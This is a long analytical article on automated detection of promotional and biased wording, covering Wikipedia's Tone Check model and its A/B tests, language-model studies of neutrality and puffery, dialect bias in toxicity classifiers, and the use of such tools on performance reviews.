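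The way the team collected test edits probably made them easier to classify. It looked for promotional examples among edits that other people had reverted with a comment about neutrality, and for neutral examples among experienced users' edits to the same articles. A model could separate these two groups well and still do poorly on a newcomer's mildly enthusiastic description of a museum, which doesn't clearly belong in either.

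The Wikimedia Foundation's *Document Tone Check model confidence threshold configurability on mediawiki.org* reports that testing suggested the model matched volunteers' judgement 95% of the time overall at the default threshold of 0.8. The share of flags shown to newcomers that are correct could be lower, because it also depends on how many edits are promotional. If the model correctly classified 95% of promotional edits and 95% of neutral ones, and one newcomer edit in ten was promotional, about 68% of its flags would be correct.

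In September 2025 the Foundation began preparing a second review, which grew to cover 15 more languages. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Enable volunteer evaluation of Tone Check model in additional languages* (2025) called for preparing 150 edits per language and having at least three volunteers judge at least 30 each. Suitable edits were hard to find. Some Hebrew samples only added a source, and many Arabic ones only put an article into a category, so there was no tone to judge.

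Volunteers also reported problems with the Polish, Dutch, German and Latvian samples. For Dutch and German, the team switched to passages from the data it had used to train and validate the model, because it could be sure these included real tone problems. But models usually do better on text they have learned from, so agreement on these passages may overstate how well the model handles new edits.

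The samples also show that a threshold of 0.8 can affect languages very differently. In one batch, the passages that the model flagged had an average probability of 0.82 in Italian, 0.66 in German and 0.58 in Latvian, even though the team had looked for high-scoring examples. Of the 15 languages, only Italian had an average above 0.8. In most of the others, volunteers were probably judging many flags that newcomers would not see at the default setting.

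The Wikimedia Foundation's *AI/ML Request* lists 17 supported languages, including all 15 from the second review except Hebrew, Dutch and Norwegian. The team now wants about 1,000 labelled samples for each language it adds, which would make the results much more reliable. If volunteers agreed with 60 of 75 flags, precision would be 80%, with a standard 95% interval of about 71% to 89%. If they agreed with 400 of 500, precision would still be 80%, but the interval would narrow to about 76% to 84%.

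### What the threshold trades away

Tone Check's default threshold of 0.8 is a minimum score, not the share of promotional edits it catches. Each language edition of Wikipedia can choose its own threshold. The Wikimedia Foundation's *ToneCheck.js*, part of the software behind the card, gives a range from 0.5 to 1.

The Wikimedia Foundation set a stricter requirement early on, of at least 90% certainty. The sentence about "a great example of work", which scored 0.882, would trigger a card at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9. Many editors would probably want it flagged.

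A low threshold risks misleading newcomers, who are ill-equipped to recognise a wrong flag, even though a card takes only seconds to dismiss. They may delete a sound sentence or conclude that harmless wording is against the rules.

A wiki can also choose which types of page the check covers and limit it by an editor's experience or login status. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Enable volunteers to explicitly configure how Tone Check behaves* (2025) lists exemptions for particular words as a possible addition. An exemption could cover the name of the Best Western hotel chain, which one contributor to the discussion mentioned as a harmless use of "best". A developer thought the software could easily skip exact phrases, but the team could not tune the model to each wiki's conventions. If editors on one Wikipedia think the model wrongly flags a whole style of writing, they can do little except raise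 the threshold for everything or exclude some pages.

Wikipedias have their own policies on biased language, so *AI/ML Request* favours expanding to wikis with detailed policies and well-organised examples of biased text. That makes testing easier, but small wikis may wait longest for Tone Check, and some have few experienced editors to catch promotional wording by hand.

### Rules fixed before the results

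The Foundation tested Tone Check on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias from September 2025. Newcomers in the test group could see the card, but those in the control group could not. The team could identify the control group's edits that would have triggered a card, so it could fairly compare them with the test group's edits that did.

The Wikimedia Foundation's *[MILESTONE] Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check* (2025) sets out how the team would respond to five possible results.

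| Result | Planned response |
|---|---|
| The share of edits that people finish and publish falls by 20% or more when the card appears | Pause expansion, then limit the number of cards or rework the design |
| Reverts within 48 hours rise, or more contributors get blocked | Pause and look for patterns of abuse |
| More edits are free of biased wording and survive | Expand |
| More edits are free of biased wording, but reverts of them rise | Pause and find out why, including whether the model misses too much |
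| Wording does not improve, but there is no serious harm | Pause and find out why the tool has no effect |

Only one of these results leads to expansion, and it requires evidence of a benefit, so a harmless but useless tool would not have spread even if nobody had complained.

The rules are less clear about how much evidence the team needed. Completion had to fall by a fifth before it counted as a problem, but the table gives no minimum for a rise in reverts. With few edits to compare, chance could easily produce a small rise or fall.

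The team also apparently planned to use the model's own tag to judge whether a published edit contained biased wording. If so, a newcomer who changed a few words until the card disappeared would count as a success, even if the new sentence was just as promotional. Reverts are a useful second measure because people decide when to make them. But editors revert for many reasons, such as a missing source, and they may take longer than 48 hours to notice a problem.

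The team listed a high rate of false positives as a risk and planned to track how many people declined to revise and said the card was irrelevant. None of the five responses depends on this number, so a tool that often gave bad advice could still have qualified for expansion.

### The first two weeks

The Wikimedia Foundation's *[A/B Test] Report on Tone Check leading indicators* (2025) covers 8 to 22 September. People in the test group published 1,377 edits that added new content, and the card appeared in 125 of them (9%). About 97% of the model's responses arrived within a second, and people published only 0.6% of edits before the model had returned a result.

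Newcomers completed 66.7% of the edits in which the card appeared, compared with 68.3% of equivalent edits in the control group. The Foundation calls this a 2.3% fall, so its percentages are relative changes. The first rule would therefore have applied only if completion had fallen below about 55%.

The exact number of edits behind these percentages is unclear. The card appeared in 421 editing sessions, but 125 published edits are 30% of 421, so the Foundation must have calculated completion on some other basis. Even with 421 edits in each group, a standard 95% interval for the change in completion rate would run from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 5. The result is good evidence against a collapse in completion but does not rule out a modest loss.

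Of the published edits in which a card appeared, 57% included at least one dismissal. Some edits had several cards, so the share of cards dismissed may be different. The figure also excludes people who saw a card and abandoned their edit. About 43% of the edits had no dismissal. By comparison, 26.6% of ICLR reviewers updated their reviews after feedback, but they had to reopen reviews they had already finished.

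The dismissal rate, like the adoption rate at ICLR, is weak evidence of the model's precision. It was 63.8% on desktop and 39% on mobile. Perhaps the model made more mistakes on desktop edits, or people on phones were more inclined to follow the card's suggestion. The team planned to compare the reasons people gave for declining.

Reverts fell by 5.3% on desktop and 19% on mobile, compared with control-group edits that would have triggered the card. The Foundation cautioned that many of its findings needed more data. The dismissal rates imply that roughly 90 of the 125 edits came from desktop and 35 from mobile. If editors normally reverted about 17% of such edits, they would revert six of the 35. One revert more or fewer would then change the mobile rate by about a sixth, so the 19% fall could easily be due to chance.

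The revert rate for all new-content edits did not change significantly, which is unsurprising given that the card appeared in only 9% of them. At the same assumed rate of 17%, editors would normally revert about 21 of 125 flagged edits. Reducing that number by around 10% would mean about two fewer reverts in two weeks. This hardly changes anyone's workload, though the saving could grow if the tool covered more wikis or flagged more edits.

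Editors reverted 24.7% of edits with several cards, compared with 13.8% of those with one. Edits with several flagged passages are likely to be longer or more promotional, and either could raise the chance of a revert, so the difference doesn't show that the extra cards made the edits worse.

### Who chooses to revise

The most impressive early result is that when newcomers revised their text in response to the card, editors reverted their edits at little more than half the rate of equivalent edits in the control group. The same result could appear even if the card had no effect on reverts, so it doesn't show that revising nearly halves the risk of a revert.

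Suppose that 43 of every 100 newcomers are willing to take advice and that, with or without a card, editors revert 10% of their edits and 25% of the edits by the other 57. The control group contains both kinds of newcomers, so its revert rate is about 19%. In the test group, the 43 willing newcomers revise and the rest decline. The revert rate among those who revise is 10%, little more than half the control rate, even though the card has not prevented any reverts.

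Newcomers choose whether to follow advice about tone, just as the ICLR reviewers chose whether to update their reviews. Those who follow it may also be more careful with sources and formatting. A much higher revert rate among those who declined could therefore result from either the unchanged tone or this difference in care.

Comparing all edits that triggered a card with all those that would have triggered one is fairer, because it includes people who declined. It can still mislead if the card causes some newcomers to give up. Of every 100 flagged drafts in the control group, about 68 reached publication, and at a revert rate of 17%, editors would revert between 11 and 12 of them. In the test group, between one and two fewer drafts reached publication. If editors would have reverted all the missing drafts, the revert rate would fall from 17% to about 15%, even if the others were no better.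 That would be a relative fall of about 12%, more than the fall on desktop.

One of the team's main measures, the share of all flagged drafts that people publish and editors leave in place, avoids this problem. In this example, it would be about 57% in both groups, correctly showing that the card had not produced more good edits. The measure also makes it easier to see the harm from a card that discourages newcomers, because abandoned drafts still count in the total.

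### Nine per cent or 56 per cent

The Wikimedia Foundation had reason to expect Tone Check to appear more often than it did. An October 2024 analysis cited in the Foundation's *Product Analytics* found peacock words in 56% of the new-content edits that newer volunteers published on English Wikipedia. Tone Check appeared in only 9% of such edits in its first two weeks.

These percentages measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that Tone Check missed five out of six promotional edits. The 2024 analysis counted edits that contained peacock words, even if, apparently, those words didn't dominate the passage or break a rule. Tone Check flags a passage only if the model gives it a high enough probability of having a tone problem. English Wikipedia also was not part of the Tone Check test, and the French, Japanese and Portuguese editions have their own languages, policies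 and newcomers.

The 2024 figures give reason to doubt that 56% would be a sensible target. Editors reverted 22% of edits with peacock words and left the other 78% in place for at least a while. Some of those probably deserved attention that nobody had time to give, but others may have used a word like "famous" reasonably. If Tone Check had flagged every edit with a peacock word, most of the cards would have been about edits that experienced editors did not revert.

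Edits with peacock words were 46.7% more likely to be reverted than other new-content edits, which implies a revert rate of about 15% for the others. Because 56% of edits contained peacock words, the difference of 7 percentage points comes to about 4 extra reverts per 100 edits. Tone may not explain all of these, since longer edits are more likely to contain peacock words and also more likely to contain other mistakes.

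The 9% could still be too low. The team considered testing a lower threshold but decided against it because changing the model's settings on the three test wikis would have made the main test's results harder to interpret. Waiting was sensible, because the extra cards from a lower threshold would have lower scores and would probably be wrong more often, so newcomers might respond to them differently.

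### The rollout and Revise Tone

The Wikimedia Foundation's *[MILESTONE] Offer Tone Check as default-on feature at partner wikis* made wider use depend on the results of the full test. After its final analysis, the Foundation planned to turn Tone Check on by default for newcomers on the three test wikis in the week of 23 March 2026. The Foundation's *Create way for volunteers to review and offer feedback about Tone Check* lists that step as complete and default use on all wikis as unfinished. The decision to go ahead suggests that the team considered the final results good enough under its rules, but it does not by itself show how large the benefit was.

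The Foundation has also applied the model to published articles. The Revise Tone feature shows newcomers a passage that may be promotional and guides them in rewriting it. The newcomer decides what to change, and other editors can revert the result. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Revise Tone* ticket on edit tags, each of these edits gets a tag so that experienced editors can monitor its quality.

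Revise Tone can miss far more passages than Tone Check can and still work. It only needs a supply of suitable passages, so the team can choose those with high scores and leave the rest alone. However, its users did not write the passage and may know nothing about the subject. Because they have asked for a task, they may also be less inclined to decide that the passage is fine as it is.

The Wikimedia Foundation scheduled a test of Revise Tone on the Arabic, English, French and Portuguese Wikipedias for late January 2026, but then had to change it. The Foundation's *Update and Restart Revise Tone Experiment* (2026) explains that the software had put Revise Tone at the top of the test group's task list. Newcomers in that group were therefore less likely to come across Add a Link, the easiest task and the one newcomers did best. As a result, the test group could have done worse than the control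 group even if Revise Tone was a good task.

In the new version, the team stopped putting Revise Tone first. The test group could choose between Revise Tone and Add a Link, while the control group could choose between Add a Link and Copyedit, the existing task for improving an article's language. The new version therefore tested the effect of replacing Copyedit with Revise Tone.

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Revise Tone Structured Task* (2026) reports that task completion was 38.7% higher than with Copyedit and that edit quality did not fall. The increase is relative, so if 20 of every 100 newcomers had completed a Copyedit task, about 28 would have completed Revise Tone. The Foundation ended the test on 9 July and made the feature available to everyone on the four wikis, with plans to add more.

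The team published its results as soon as they reached statistical significance. This can exaggerate an effect if researchers keep checking the data with a statistical method that doesn't account for repeated checks. Still, the 38.7% increase is large enough that some of it is probably real, and Revise Tone could plausibly cause an increase by picking out a passage to work on.

But higher completion does not show that the articles became more neutral. The project's main measure of a constructive edit is whether it survives for 48 hours. If the model wrongly flags a sound sentence and a newcomer replaces it with another, the edit will usually survive and count as a completed task. To find out how often this happens, experienced editors would need to read a sample of the original passages and decide whether each one needed changing.

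## Testing language models on biased wording

Tone Check's model learned from wording that Wikipedia editors had changed. An organisation with no such record could write its rule into a prompt and ask a general-purpose language model to apply it. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Seeing Like an AI* with Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which tells editors, among other things, to avoid stating opinions as facts and to prefer nonjudgmental language. Three models tried to distinguish edits that broke the policy from edits that followed it. The best accuracy was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

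The study tested ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium, and first appeared as a preprint in 2024. In *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*, a research roundup in Wikipedia's community newspaper, Bayer and Bri call ChatGPT 3.5 "rather dated". The percentages may no longer hold, but tests of much newer models have found some of the same kinds of mistake.

### What the models got wrong

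The edits came from the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus, which another research team had built by searching 423,823 revisions from 2004 to 2019 for those that an editor had justified on grounds of neutrality. The corpus pairs each biased edit with the editor's replacement. Ashkinaze and colleagues drew 300 edits, half biased and half neutral, and showed them to the models without the surrounding article.

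One prompt gave no definition of neutrality, another listed the main points of Wikipedia's policy, and a third narrowed the policy to matters of wording. The team tried each with and without ten labelled examples on the same topic. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any model's accuracy. The highest score among these tests was 63%, for GPT-4 with the policy and no examples. The 64% came from a more elaborate prompt with 20 worked examples, which the team tested on only about 90 edits, so the extra point means very little.

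The models had similar accuracy but made different mistakes. These figures combine the results from the six main prompts.

| | ChatGPT 3.5 | Mistral-Medium | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased edits flagged (recall) | 76% | 51% | 61% |
| Neutral edits wrongly flagged | 66% | 34% | 40% |
| Flags that were right (precision) | 54% | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 55% | 59% | 61% |

ChatGPT 3.5 flagged far too many edits, including two-thirds of the neutral ones. Mistral-Medium flagged too few and missed nearly half of the biased ones. GPT-4's errors were split about equally between flagging neutral edits and missing biased ones. Every prompt included an instruction to count even a slight violation as bias. This may have encouraged flags, but all three models received it, so it can't explain the difference between them.

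Even GPT-4's flags would be unreliable on ordinary text. If one edit in ten were biased, instead of one in two, only about 14% of its flags would be right.

The models did best when an edit contained an obviously subjective word, such as "brilliant" in "brilliant demonstration". They also flagged such words when the writer was only reporting what someone else had said. One edit described an advertisement that called Barack Obama a hypocrite, and GPT-4 flagged this as an opinion stated as fact. Mistral-Medium made the same mistake with a sentence about Iran's rulers, who had denounced the necktie as a decadent symbol of Western oppression.

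Some of the errors may be in the labels, which each record what one editor decided at one moment. In one case, an editor changed a claim that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" many conditions to say it "treats" them. This is if anything a stronger claim, but the corpus labels the new version neutral. It also labels a sentence about how far people can see across Illinois on a clear day as biased, though the sentence contains no loaded words.

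Ashkinaze and colleagues estimated that changes unrelated to bias, which make up about 6% of the corpus, altered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. That estimate doesn't cover changes that a second editor might have disputed. It is hard to tell how far 64% falls below a good human score without knowing how often experienced editors would agree on these edits.

### What the rewrites changed

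The team then asked GPT-4 to rewrite 200 biased edits, either directly or after writing a critique. They tried each approach with and without an instruction to change as few words as possible.

On average, GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but the editors had removed only 37% of the words that GPT-4 did. Excluding common words such as "the", GPT-4 changed about 14 words per edit, while the editors changed about 4. The editors mostly deleted words, whereas GPT-4 added more than it removed.

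With stricter instructions, a larger share of GPT-4's removals matched the editors', but it missed more of the words they removed. When it rewrote directly and had to change as little as possible, 47% of its removals matched and it caught 67% of the words the editors removed. With a critique first and no limit on changes, the figures were 29% and 89%.

Removing the right word doesn't guarantee a neutral sentence. One original described the photographer Mathew Brady as "noted". A GPT-4 rewrite changed this to "widely recognized for his contributions to photography", which is no improvement. Another original began with "Unfortunately" and said that people in Java rarely used a certain language, especially because they thought it was out of date. The editor replaced only "Unfortunately". One of GPT-4's versions attributed the decline to "changes in linguistic preferences", which left out what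 people thought of the language.

GPT-4 sometimes did better than the editor. In one rewrite, it wrote that the herbal medicine clinic "claims to treat" various conditions, which doesn't endorse the treatment. The 37% therefore measures agreement with the editors, and some of the other 63% may have been good changes.

### Why readers preferred them

Ashkinaze and colleagues showed 147 American crowdworkers pairs of rewrites, one by a Wikipedia editor and one by GPT-4, which had been told to change little. The crowdworkers didn't know which was which. They chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time. In a follow-up, 20 people could also answer that there was no substantial difference, which they did in about a fifth of cases. In the other cases, they still favoured GPT-4.

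Readers who compare two versions of a sentence can easily choose the one that reads better, even though the neutrality rule concerns only whether the wording takes a side. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that better grammar, smoother rhythm and cautious phrasing, none of which the rule requires, influenced the ratings. The crowdworkers also saw each version with its changes marked, so a heavily edited sentence may have looked more thorough.

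The raters' preference for GPT-4's versions still matters, since an encyclopedia exists for its readers. Carelessness probably doesn't explain it, because raters who had answered all three training questions correctly chose GPT-4's version as more neutral 75% of the time. But the raters were not Wikipedia editors, and they judged isolated sentences. They didn't have to check the additions against the article's sources or explain the changes to the original writer.

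Whoever makes the final decision has to check the model's flags and rewrites. An editor can check a flag on one word at a glance, but a rewrite with 14 changed words may take several minutes. An editor who accepts the rewrite for one good deletion also accepts every other change. Two of the researchers checked 48 rewrites by hand and found mostly needless hedges and no invented facts, but an editor can't know that without looking. According to Bayer and Bri, cleaning up after language models was a major complaint in the discussions that led English Wikipedia to ban their unreviewed output.

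A tool could avoid much of this by marking the words that seem to break the rule and letting the writer fix them. If it must suggest new wording, it could offer only the smallest change that removes the problem.

### How an older classifier scored 0.963

*Detection of Puffery on the English Wikipedia* (Bertsch and Bethard, 2021) reported far better results with a much smaller model. Bertsch and Bethard trained RoBERTa, a relative of the BERT model behind Tone Check, to find puffery, which is praise that contains no verifiable information. The model reached an F1 score of 0.963.

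GPT-4's F1 in the neutrality test works out at 0.61. F1 can be misleading here, because a program that flagged every sentence in a balanced test would score 0.67. ChatGPT 3.5 was less accurate than GPT-4 but has a slightly higher F1, 0.63, because it flagged more sentences.

The two tests involve very different tasks. Bertsch and Bethard took 284 sentences that Wikipedia editors had tagged as puffery and matched each with a random sentence from a different article on a similar topic, so the sentences in each pair differ in many ways. In the neutrality corpus, the biased and neutral versions of a sentence may differ by a single word, which gives a model far fewer clues. That corpus also includes subtler kinds of bias than praise.

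Bertsch and Bethard found that their choice of comparison sentences had a large effect on classifier scores. With sentences from the same article, a simple classifier based only on individual words scored 0.54, partly because many of the supposedly clean sentences were themselves puffery. With sentences from random articles, it scored 0.78, but it seemed to rely on topic, since editors tag articles on education, film and business more often. The researchers rejected that dataset and used one with sentences matched by topic, on which the same classifier scored 0.66.

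Citations made an even bigger difference. When RoBERTa read only the words, it scored 0.726, not far above the score for flagging everything. When the researchers added a marker wherever a citation stood, it scored 0.963. This makes sense because Wikipedia allows praise that reliable sources support. However, the markers showed only where the citations stood, so a writer might fool RoBERTa by attaching an irrelevant source. The example edits that Ashkinaze and colleagues print from the neutrality test have no citation markers.

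The test set had 57 sentences, so a score of 0.963 reflects about two mistakes. Three more mistakes would have lowered the score to about 0.92. Bertsch and Bethard also warn that puffery is rare in real articles and that their classifier might flag too much there.

Wikipedia doesn't let bots make changes on subjective matters, so the researchers built one that only lists pages for volunteers to check. It reads 15 random sentences from a page and lists the page if more than half look like puffery. That keeps false positives down, but the bot will miss a page with only one or two promotional sentences.

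### Have newer models closed the gap?

In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5, on 50 news articles. Two trained annotators had marked nine kinds of wording in the articles that could bias a reader, such as stereotypes or citing an expert's credentials in place of evidence. One of the researchers had settled the annotators' disagreements.

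The models were fairly good at naming the kinds of biased wording in an article. With ten annotated articles as examples, their F1 scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.69, while the two annotators scored 0.745 against each other. The models were much worse at finding the biased passages. The best model scored 0.22, compared with 0.50 for the annotators.

The second task is closer to flagging, since a writer needs to know which words to change. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* reported that models were good at identifying problem passages in abusive text. They don't seem to be as good at identifying these subtler kinds of bias.

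Like the older models, the new ones reacted to surface cues. On average, they found excessive negativity in 39 articles, compared with 23 for the human annotators, and misuse of authority in 30, compared with 19. All six flagged a sentence that only attributed a fact to a public health agency. But the annotators had a detailed codebook and the models had one-line definitions, so better instructions might reduce these errors.

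Scores are much higher on BABE, a collection of news sentences that experts have labelled as biased or unbiased. In *MABPD* (Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues, 2026), three model agents analyse each text and debate their disagreements. The system gives no weight to claims of bias without evidence from the text. It scored an F1 of 83.4%, compared with 84.1% for the best system trained on the task.

But newer models may not explain the higher scores. *HierBias* (2026) lists a prompting method from 2024 that scored 0.819 on BABE, though the two figures may not be exactly comparable. A language model could therefore already do well on news sentences at around the time that GPT-4 was scoring 0.61 on Wikipedia edits. The choice of test accounts for about 20 points, while two years of progress on BABE accounts for only one or two.

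The 2024 method scored lower, 0.745, on BASIL, a second news dataset. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) warns of a similar problem with classifiers trained on Wikipedia editors' decisions, which generally work well on Wikipedia but may pick up differences in style unrelated to neutrality on outside text. An employer who wants to check staff appraisals should therefore test a detector on appraisals and give little weight to its scores on news or encyclopedia text.

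### Whose wording gets flagged

A detector's average accuracy can hide large differences between groups of writers. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on tweets labelled by crowdworkers. They compared its errors on African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them, with those on English more typical of white Americans. Of the tweets that the crowdworkers had not labelled offensive, the classifier marked 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the others.

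Overall accuracy, however, was higher for African American English (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%), probably because the crowdworkers had called most of the African American English tweets offensive, so a classifier that tended to do the same usually agreed with them.

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found that classifiers trained on five datasets tended to flag tweets in African American English more often than tweets in white-aligned English. One classifier marked 17.3% of the former as offensive and 6.5% of the latter. Nobody had labelled these tweets as offensive or not, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in what people wrote. When the researchers compared only tweets that contained the same keyword, the gap usually shrank but did not disappear.

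The labels are part of the problem. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, and 42.5% of the answers were yes. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the dialect, and to 30.1% when they encouraged crowdworkers to consider the writer's likely race. Some respondents may only have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even so, the drop suggests that many of the original labels came from people who didn't know how speakers of the dialect use these words.

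Old classifiers remain in use. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested one called toxic-bert and found that it scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than standard American English. A single threshold applied to such scores flags African American English more often.

Larger language models still have trouble recognizing reclaimed slurs, which community members use to express pride or friendship. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model systems, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on 300 posts that contained one of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had judged whether each post used the slur in this way. None of the systems reliably matched their judgments, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Longer definitions in the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

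The test was hard and not always fair. The community members had to assume that the writer belonged to the group, but a moderation system often lacks that information. Llama Guard 3 only reports whether a text is unsafe and in which category. The researchers counted every "unsafe" verdict as a derogatory reading, though the system might have flagged the post for another reason, such as sexual content.

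A writer's dialect can also affect the rewrites a model suggests. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open-weight models were more likely to use standard English when continuing a passage in African American English. This tendency was strongest with double negatives, as in "ain't nobody". A tool that rewrites a flagged sentence could therefore remove the writer's dialect along with the problem, much as GPT-4 made changes that the neutrality rule didn't require.

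One possible source of bias is the reward models that score a language model's answers during training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that these models matched human preferences about 4% less often on African American English.

Tests that only mention a writer's race may miss bias against the writer's dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier research in which models such as GPT-4 gave positive descriptions of African Americans when the prompt named their race, but negative ones when only the dialect suggested it. A better test would give the model the same message in two dialects.

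None of these comparisons covers people who write in a second language, and the results for African American English may not apply to them. Second-language writers might get more flags for curt or unclear wording, for example because they leave out a softening phrase that a native speaker would add. An organisation could test this by having people pick out texts with no real problem from second-language and native writers, then comparing how often the model flags each group's texts. It would need about 430 of these texts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 5% and 10%.

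### When the same text gets a different flag

A model can also flag the same text differently each time it is run. Fettach and De Bie got different outputs when they repeated a query, even with the models' randomness setting at zero, and had to average their results over several runs.

The form of the question can greatly change how many comments a model wrongly flags as toxic. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) reports GPT-4o's false positives on a set of 30,000 online comments. The model produced 2,263 when it answered yes or no. When it gave a rating instead, it produced 5,394 if a rating of 3 or more counted as toxic, and 502 if the cut-off was 4.

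Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. In the neutrality test, adding ten examples cut the share of edits that ChatGPT 3.5 flagged from 83% to 59%. Its accuracy rose by only about two percentage points, so checking accuracy alone would have missed most of the change.

Switching models can also change how much gets flagged. Over the same edits and prompts, ChatGPT 3.5 flagged 71% and GPT-4, from the same developer, flagged 51%. An organisation that moved from one to the other would have seen its flags fall by more than a quarter, even though its writers had not changed. Recent models differ too. The six in the news test found hindsight bias, wording that makes an outcome seem predictable after the fact, in an average of 7.5 articles out of 50, while Claude Opus 4.8 found it in only 1.7.

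Keeping the same prompt and model version prevents some of these changes, but suppliers can alter or withdraw a model. Chance and Chang note that Perspective API, a toxicity detector that many platforms have relied on, is being phased out.

Before switching to a new version of a model, an organisation can run the old and new versions on a fixed set of texts with known human decisions. It should compare the individual flags as well as the totals. Two versions that each judge 60% of the texts correctly could disagree on as many as 80% of them, if they are never wrong about the same text.

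## Performance reviews and job advertisements

Suppose a manager writes in an employee's annual review, "She can be abrasive and needs more presence." A language model could fairly flag most of this line. "Abrasive" labels her personality without describing anything she did. "Presence" might mean speaking up in meetings, spending more days in the office or looking more confident in front of clients. The line gives no example of either fault and suggests no action.

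The model would flag the same eight words whether or not the criticism is fair, and only the manager can say what happened. If the employee interrupted a client twice during a presentation, the manager could describe the meeting and ask her to let clients finish before she answers. If she correctly told a senior colleague that his figures were wrong, the criticism is unfair, and the manager should delete it and reconsider any rating based on it.

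A tool that rewrites the line could make it worse. "She has a direct style and would benefit from developing her executive presence" sounds more professional, but it still contains no example or suggested action. It also removes the word "abrasive", which might have led someone to ask the manager for a reason. The model could only be more specific by inventing an incident, so it would do better to highlight "abrasive" and ask for an example.

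Colleagues' comments, which managers often use in reviews, can be unfair too. In Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025), Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that models lack the judgement to tell fair comments from biased ones, or even relevant comments from irrelevant ones. A manager who knows that two colleagues have fallen out can discount what one writes about the other.

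### Gendered and vague wording

It is harder to tell whether the manager would have called a man abrasive, because there is nothing to compare a single review with. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many reviews. Correll, Weisshaar and colleagues studied 88 features of the language in reviews at a Fortune 500 technology company (*Inside the Black Box of Organizational Life*, 2020). Managers were equally likely to credit men and women with technical ability, but they tended to see women as too aggressive and men as too soft.

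Correll and colleagues also compared the wording of reviews with the numerical ratings and found that men whom managers described as "taking charge" tended to get the highest ratings, but women described the same way did not. A model that reads one review at a time can't detect this difference, because the phrase is harmless in each review. Someone has to compare the ratings of men and women who received similar descriptions.

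Women's reviews may also be less useful to them. Nittle (2021), in *The Language of Gender Bias in Performance Reviews*, a Stanford article about the same study, quotes Correll as saying that critical feedback tells men what to do to get promoted, while feedback to women tends to be vaguer. According to the Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Who gets feedback, who gives it*, another workplace study, *Taking the Time* (Nelson, Brewer and colleagues, 2023), found that women were less likely to receive meaningful evaluations, whatever their supervisor's gender.

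There is a case for flagging vagueness before gendered words, because the model only has to judge whether a criticism comes with an example, not whether "abrasive" is sexist. Managers also get the same request for an example whoever the review is about. If women's reviews are vaguer on average, women would also benefit more from the flags.

Giving assessors a fixed list of words doesn't necessarily remove gender differences. The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *From dependable to panicky* describes 4,344 leadership assessments of students at the US Naval Academy, in which assessors had to choose from 44 positive and 45 negative traits. They still chose more negative words for women, according to a summary of the research in *Gender stereotypes, language and performance* (Della Giusta, Jaworska and colleagues, 2026).

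Della Giusta and colleagues had linguists annotate 1,054 performance reviews from an international services company. The linguists marked "agentive" words, which present a person as assertive or competitive, and "communal" words, which present a person as cooperative or nurturing. Men and women received about the same number of agentive words, roughly 12 in a review of 100 words. A tool that looked for a shortage of agentive words in women's reviews would have found little to flag.

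At this company, agentive words were more strongly associated with better ratings for women than for men. Women were about 1.5% more likely than men to be rated as outperforming when a review contained 10 of these words, and about 7.5% more likely when it contained 20. With 90 agentive words, the most in any review, the gap was almost 36%. Few reviews can have contained close to that many, since the average review was only about 100 words long.

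This seems to conflict with Correll's finding about "taking charge", though the companies differ and agentive language is much broader than one phrase. The services company's 1,054 reviews are also weaker evidence than they might seem, because they concerned only 164 employees and each person's rating entered the analysis about six times. The difference between men and women met only a loose test of statistical significance, and Della Giusta and colleagues call their language results suggestive once they allow for differences between managers and other factors.

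Even a firmer result would not justify telling managers to add assertive words to women's reviews. Managers presumably use such words because the work was good. Groups of managers also decided the final ratings in meetings where they discussed each employee, so adding a word like "decisive" to a review might not have changed anyone's mind.

Few employers have enough reviews to run this kind of comparison themselves. Telling a 10% rate from a 5% rate would take about 430 reviews for each group, as it would for second-language and native writers. Della Giusta and colleagues had every review of the company's assistant directors from one round, but only about 340 were about women.

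### How accurately can a model flag a review?

Independent tests that compare language models' output with human labels on real performance reviews are hard to find. Nora Jenkins Townson, who runs an outside human resources service for technology companies, has heard numerous start-ups claim to have "fixed" performance reviews, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Carrier Management (2025). These sales claims don't show how many of a tool's flags are correct.

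Della Giusta and colleagues did try an older kind of software, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), on their reviews. LIWC scores a text's tone by comparing its words with fixed lists. It found some negative tone in 117 of the 1,054 reviews. The researchers read the ones it had scored as most negative and found that they weren't negative at all. The company asked managers to comment on risk management, for example, so a word like "risk" could appear in a compliment.

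A language model takes context into account and would probably avoid many of these mistakes. The number is unknown, and the closest tests use other kinds of text. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges*, a 2025 paper on talent management research, compared how models and people judged whether themes matched written material. Nova Pro, an Amazon model, agreed with the human ratings 76% of the time. Some of that agreement may be due to chance, because the paper's other measures of agreement for the same comparison are between 0.34 and 0.57.

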